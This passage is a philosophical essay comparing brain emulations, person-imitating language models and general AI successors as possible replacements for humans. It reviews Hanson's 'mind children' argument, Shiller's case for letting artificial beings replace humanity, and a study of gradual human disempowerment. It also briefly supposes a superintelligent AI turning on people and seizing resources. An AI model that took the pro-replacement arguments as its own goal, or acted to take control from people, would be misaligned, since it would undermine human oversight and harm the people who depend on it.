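Biological humans could also give way to AI successors, which are artificial systems that take over roles or control once held by humans but are not copied from a human brain. The most likely candidates today are systems based on large language models, which learn to predict text written by many millions of people and which developers then train further to be useful and well behaved. Language models that developers set up to imitate one particular person fall somewhere between emulations and these general systems.

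| | Emulation | Imitation of one person | General AI successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A scan of one brain | A language model plus one person's writings or answers | The output of many millions of people |
| Memories of a human life | The original's | Whatever the person recorded | None of its own |
| Values | Inherited from the original | The person's account of them, mixed with the model's own training | Instilled by training |
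| Architecture | The brain's, as closely as the model follows it | A language model's | Whatever its engineers choose |
| Grounds for ascribing experience | It shares the organisation of a being that had experiences | Its behaviour and design | Its behaviour and design |
| Copying and editing | Possible, because it is software | Possible, because it is software | Possible, because it is software |

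None of the three has any genetic descent.

### What each one would inherit

If someone asked about a childhood dog that Ruth's diary never mentions, a language model trained on the diary would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would consult her memory or say it had no memory of one.

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the model fails because a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the brain that wrote it. If Ruth wrote 300 words a day for fifty years, her diary would take up about 33 megabytes, while even a mouse emulation needs some 30,000 times as much memory. Many different brains could have written the same diary, so the model can't be used to identify which one did.

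The emulation would sometimes be wrong, because people misremember their childhoods. If Ruth sincerely believed she had owned a dog that was really her cousin's, a faithful emulation would describe owning it just as confidently. But its answer would have the same cause as hers. Letters, photographs and recordings would help the language model with the events they covered, but its answers about the rest would be guesses.

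Emulations and AI successors also get their values differently. Ruth's emulation would start with her values, and her friends could say how she had behaved over fifty years when she was tired, tempted or angry. An AI successor's values come from training, and its developers have to infer them from tests. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a hope that brain emulation will lead to AI systems with an architecture like ours, which might be easier to align with human values. Familiarity would probably help us predict such systems, but it would not make them kind, since human brains produce cruel people as well as kind ones.

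The evidence for experience is also stronger for emulations, but only if functionalism is true. An accurate emulation is organised like a being that certainly had experiences, and Chalmers's neuron-by-neuron replacement ends in something very like an emulation, not a language model. A functionalist could therefore be confident that Ruth's emulation has experiences and still be unsure about an AI successor. If Searle, Seth or integrated information theory is right, neither would have human-like experiences on an ordinary computer.

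Interviewing an AI successor to find out whether it is conscious would be no more useful than interviewing an emulation. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed asking machines about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, which should be hard to grasp without conscious experience. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think advanced language models could easily pass this test unless their training prevented it. The models' training data includes a great deal of human writing about souls and out-of-body experiences, which is a reason to distrust the test.

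### Imitations of particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews with 1,052 Americans to make language models answer questions as each person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life and opinions, the models matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone gave the same answer to 80% of the questions both times, a model with this score would answer about 68% of all the questions correctly.

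*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites figures that appear to come from a later version of the study. The models scored 0.83 on the survey with interviews alone and 0.86 with survey answers added, where 1 means a model predicts a person as well as she predicts herself. They did worse on economic games, at 0.66. But a model given only a person's demographic details already scored 0.74 on the survey. The interviews therefore closed only about a third of the gap between that score and 1.

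Peng and colleagues later ran 19 studies, with less encouraging results, using models that had each been given more than 500 of one person's answers about herself (*Who are you?*, 2026). Across 164 outcomes, the models' responses correlated with the people's own at only 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. The models did only modestly better than one given no information about the individual.

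A model can score well on accuracy but badly on correlation. If 80% of people say that they trust their doctor, a model that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its predictions don't distinguish one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found this pattern in many of them. Their average errors were low because their predictions stayed near the population average. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was the most convincing exception, but only on some traits. Newer models might do better.

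People's writing style is also hard to capture. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that giving models richer profiles brought the content of their writing closer to that of people's writing, at least in English, but did not make them better at reproducing a particular person's style.

Language models are much better at resembling people in general than at resembling one particular person. Lavazza and Vilaça cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which GPT-4's behaviour in games and answers to a personality questionnaire closely resembled those of randomly sampled humans. An imitation of Ruth therefore begins as a model of people in general, and her answers make it slightly more like her. This is similar to adjusting a generic brain model to fit one person, which is more like the spread of a prion, which reshapes existing proteins, than the reproduction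 of a virus, which makes cells build new copies of it.

The imitation still descends partly from Ruth, because it would have answered differently if her own answers had been different. That causal link could become stronger as people leave more recordings behind. *Who are you?* describes a demanding test called IMPersona, in which a model learns from a person's message history and people who know that person judge whether they are chatting with a human. Even a model that fooled Ruth's sister every time would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

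### Whether AI successors are descendants too

People who talk about "mind children" sometimes treat emulations and AI systems as the same thing. In the Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), a guest recalls a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would have to think about reproducing biologically, and that people could upload their consciousness instead. Nobody can do this today, and a language model is not an upload of any person.

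Hanson has a better argument for calling AI systems "literally our descendants" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He defines genes as whatever parts of us code for our own and our descendants' behaviour. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least the last ten thousand years. We are now giving AI systems our habits of laughter, friendship, art, law and inquiry, and he expects them to pass these on when they build better AI systems.

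In his blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says he means the word literally. In a general theory of natural selection, a thing's descendants are the similar future things it causes, if those tend to cause more of the same. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, Hanson counts those as technically descendants too, along with a novel and the novels it inspires. He considers them not very valuable, because they share few features with the person or because the line soon ends. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and seem likely to spread widely.

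AI systems trained on human output are causally descended from humanity under the definitions used here, so Hanson is right that calling them "descendants" is more than a metaphor. However, his criteria for which descendants are worth indulging favour emulations, which would inherit far more features from a person than a language model does. The criteria also count against any AI system that harms the biological descendants people already have.

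AI systems would also inherit from many more people than emulations would. If a billion people contributed equally to an AI system's training data, each person's share would be a billionth, about the genetic share expected from an ancestor thirty generations back. Real shares would be very uneven, since some people have published millions of words and others none. But nearly everyone who had written something in public would contribute a little, whereas most of the ems in Hanson's scenario would be copies of fewer than a thousand people.

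Hanson also argues that fearing AI systems is an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even strange ones. A commenter on the blog post replied that he had not explained why we should care. Biology and tradition have taught many people to want human descendants, and calling AI systems "descendants" does not make people want them too. This objection seems right, because the fact that natural selection rewards a behaviour is not a reason to adopt it. People who use contraception, for example, are not mistaken about their own interests.

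Hanson contrasts descendants with rivals who exist alongside us, and says that future AI systems are descendants because they do not exist yet. He compares them to people who might one day settle in space. He thinks it would be wrong to keep everyone on Earth now for fear of what the settlers' descendants might do. He concedes that once both groups exist, each might reasonably promote its own side. That concession matters for AI because people alive now may have to share the world with the systems they are building.

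### Which should come first

In his 2016 essay on human legacies, Hanson argued that people alive today would have more influence on the distant future if ems arrived before other robots could do most jobs, partly because ems inherit so much from their originals. He also thought ems would be human enough to take over existing roles in firms, professions and cities without much reorganisation, so the work people put into those institutions now would be more likely to last. If ordinary robots replaced humans directly, he expected a more jarring change, perhaps to a society organised like our largest software systems.

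Ordinary robots might eventually outperform ems too. But Hanson argued that by then engineers would have been developing these robots within an em economy and borrowing parts of em brains for them. The robots would therefore preserve more of the human world than robots that had replaced us directly.

One objection is that people would also pass on their faults. An em copied from a vindictive person would be vindictive too, and would think a thousand times faster than a human. Even decent people become worse when they have unusual power. Hanson's argument is about how much influence people would have, and doesn't establish that this influence would be good.

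Emulations' advantage over AI successors might not last. If clans (groups of emulations copied from the same person) edited their members and kept whichever versions earned the most, the emulations could drift far from the original person. Emulations and AIs might then both end up with whatever traits the market rewarded.

A third objection is that trying to develop emulations sooner might speed up AI instead. Researchers who study the brain closely enough to copy one may discover general principles that others can use to build AI without copying anyone's brain. Bostrom discussed this danger in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called the result neuromorphic AI. Zanichelli and colleagues list much the same prospect, a path to AI with a brain-like architecture, as a possible benefit of emulation research. Whether it is a benefit depends on whether an AI that borrows parts of the brain's design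 also acquires the parts that make people care about each other.

Bostrom also pointed out that if emulations came first, humanity would still have to survive the arrival of advanced AI, making two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that emulations carry a 10% risk of their own but reduce the later risk from AI to 12%. The chance of surviving both transitions would be 0.9 × 0.88, or about 79%, slightly worse than the 80% chance of surviving by going straight to AI. Emulations would therefore have to make AI considerably safer to be worth the extra step.

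All of this assumes that people can choose whether emulations or other human-level AI come first. Hanson expected emulations first. He thought the necessary computers, scanners and cell models would probably be ready within about a century, or by about 2116. To estimate when other AI would reach human level, he asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no acceleration. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

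His date for ems still looks reasonable, as it is close to 2125, the median answer in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey of neuroscientists. His date for other robots looks much too late. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. The length increased more than 250 times in about three years.

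Most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear measure of success, so the trend is weaker evidence about jobs such as nursing or running a school. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this around 2050, if it happens this century. That is later than some AI companies expect, but 75 years before the median date for a human emulation.

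AI successors will therefore probably come first, which undermines the economic case for emulations in Hanson's scenario. He assumed that emulations would arrive while employers still needed many human workers. If AI systems already do most jobs cheaply, nobody would need a billion copies of a good lawyer, and emulations might exist mainly because people wanted to survive or to leave descendants. AI could also bring emulations sooner than neuroscientists expect. Software that uses AI to trace neurons has already helped to make connectomes much cheaper, and better AI might solve other problems in emulating a brain.

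Hanson had more modest suggestions for people who want to influence a future full of ordinary robots. They could leave money to organisations that would outlast them, press for strong regulation (which might have to be global), or shape the parts of today's economy that depend most on computers, since a robot society might grow out of those.

### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

Some philosophers would welcome AI successors even if emulations were available. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, using fewer resources, we should let our species die out and give them the planet. He does not propose forcing anyone. Humanity could shrink over several generations, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company.

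Shiller assumes that artificial minds could have everything that matters morally, including consciousness, and that leaving out our faults would be fairly easy. Evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, which is why we age, want things we cannot have and treat each other cruelly.

Shiller's main premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He defends it by comparison with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own profit, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to our choice, since different policies lead to different people being born. The wrong cannot be that we made those people worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Shiller concludes that the wrong lies in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, and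 that this is equally a reason to choose artificial successors with excellent lives.

He considers the reply that medicine could improve humans instead. He says our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, so starting from scratch would probably be easier. The same point counts against emulations. An emulation would escape disease and the need for farmland, which would resolve two of his complaints about humans, but it would keep the original's temper and prejudices. Editing these out of a scanned brain could be as hard as curing them in a living one.

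Shiller responds to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by arguing that engineers could make artificial beings far more varied than we are, and that a small human population could remain for diversity's sake. The second point is a bigger concession than it seems, because keeping a few thousand humans would mean not engineering our extinction.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that our faults would be easy to leave out. Shiller imagines designers choosing traits, but today's developers train systems on a vast record of human behaviour and then try to discourage the bad parts. If Hanson is right that AI systems are inheriting nearly everything they can from our culture, they are inheriting our cruelty as well as our friendship. Shiller allows that a sceptic might take his conclusion as evidence that one of his premises is false. Many readers will, and the first premise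 they doubt might be that failing to create happier beings is as bad as making future people miserable.

Danaher makes a milder case for artificial offspring, which does not require anyone to disappear. *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", human-like lives that continue after we die. Emulations could also provide this, and so could ordinary children.

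### Successors as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça want AI successors only as a fallback. They think human extinction would be a terrible loss that we should try to prevent. But if climate change or an incurable virus slowly made the Earth uninhabitable for us, they think we should build humanoid robots to carry on some of what we value.

They considered emulation and rejected it as too difficult. In a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they say they mean instructing an AI system, not uploading a mind. Some robots would succeed particular people. Each would receive many of its predecessor's memories as stories, pictures, sounds and smells, along with character traits inferred from that person's history. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to impersonate her daughter, who may be dying. Other robots would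 succeed nobody in particular and draw on average human psychology.

The robots would not be faithful copies even if the technology worked, because Lavazza and Vilaça want to filter out antisocial tendencies. People would disagree about which traits to keep and whom to replicate, so the two propose leaving these choices to a machine-learning algorithm trained as neutrally as possible. But somebody would have to choose the examples of good character used to train the algorithm, and people would disagree about those too.

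Lavazza and Vilaça claim that a robot made this way would have some psychological continuity with its predecessor. The imitation studies suggest it would have little, at least with the information researchers have used so far. A robot given a story about a summer by the sea could learn what Ruth did, but if asked about something she had never recorded, it would be in the same position as the model trained on her diary.

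They expect the robots to lack experiences but argue that such successors could still have value. The robots might behave well towards one another, preserve human knowledge and bear witness to what humans had done. They might also restart conscious life from chemicals, or find a way to make machines conscious. An Earth with these robots would keep part of its value and might later recover the rest.

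Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, replies that the money and effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. He adds that creating successors would do little against a superintelligent AI that had turned on us, since it might well seize the resources the successors needed. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors could fight back, but Erler points out that a friendly network strong enough to protect the successors from such an AI should also be strong enough to protect us.

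He accepts that some insurance may be sensible, but doubts that this form of it would provide much of value. He notes that if memory and belief are purely functional, we could even survive as unconscious machines, since Parfit's psychological continuity does not require an unbroken stream of experience. Yet few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote a great novel, if nobody was ever aware of reading it. He also doubts that a world of systems like AlphaZero, the game-playing program, would have much value if they kept improving in every field with no conscious observer.

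Lavazza and Vilaça answer that we can prepare for extinction while trying to prevent it. They also suggest that successors might combine computers with lab-grown human brain tissue, which could bring them closer to consciousness. Their plan probably needs some such change. Erler's sleepwalker is a strong objection to unconscious successors, and if we hope that the robots would one day create conscious life, we value them mainly for the beings that might come after them.

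If humanity's successors must be conscious, functionalists have a reason to favour emulations over AI systems built from scratch. A scan copies whatever organisation produces experience in the original brain, even if nobody understands it, whereas engineers building a conscious AI system might need to know what produces experience. Biological naturalists, who think consciousness depends on the brain's biology, would have more hope for brain tissue than for an emulation of it.

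### What changes if the newcomers were once human

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without anyone attacking them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what humans want. Laws might protect people for a time, but whoever gained from the change could use their new wealth to alter the laws, so losing influence in one area would lead to losing it in others.

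The economic risks to humans are the same whether the cheaper workers are emulations or AI systems. An emulation that will do a job for less than it costs to feed a person displaces that person just as an AI system would. A government that collected most of its taxes from firms run by emulations would have the same reason to neglect its human citizens. In both cases, owning shares and land could protect people for a while, but only if institutions kept enforcing their property rights.

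People might hope that emulations would differ from AI successors mainly in their affection for existing humans. The first emulations would remember their parents, children and friends, and might want to look after them. If a thousand people were emulated and each cared about fifty others, that would be 50,000 people, or about 0.0006% of the world's population. The affection might also fade quickly, because an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience more than eighty years in a calendar month. Developers could train AI systems to care about everyone, although they cannot yet be sure that such training works.

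Ems' human origins could leave biological humans politically worse off. Ems would remember being citizens and could demand the vote, and refusing them would be hard to justify. A trillion ems would outnumber eight billion people by 125 to one. Hanson expects em democracies to weight votes by speed, and if the ems all ran a thousand times faster than humans, they would have 125,000 times as many votes. AI systems that nobody recognised as persons would have no votes, though their owners could still buy influence.

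Biological humans could end up equally powerless whether emulations or AI successors took over, but the two outcomes could differ in who benefits from the economy and the state. If the emulations were conscious, these institutions would still serve beings who wanted roughly what people want, and someone who counts emulations as human could say that power had passed from one part of humanity to another. If the AI successors were not conscious, the same institutions might keep growing and making decisions while fewer and fewer conscious beings benefited from them.
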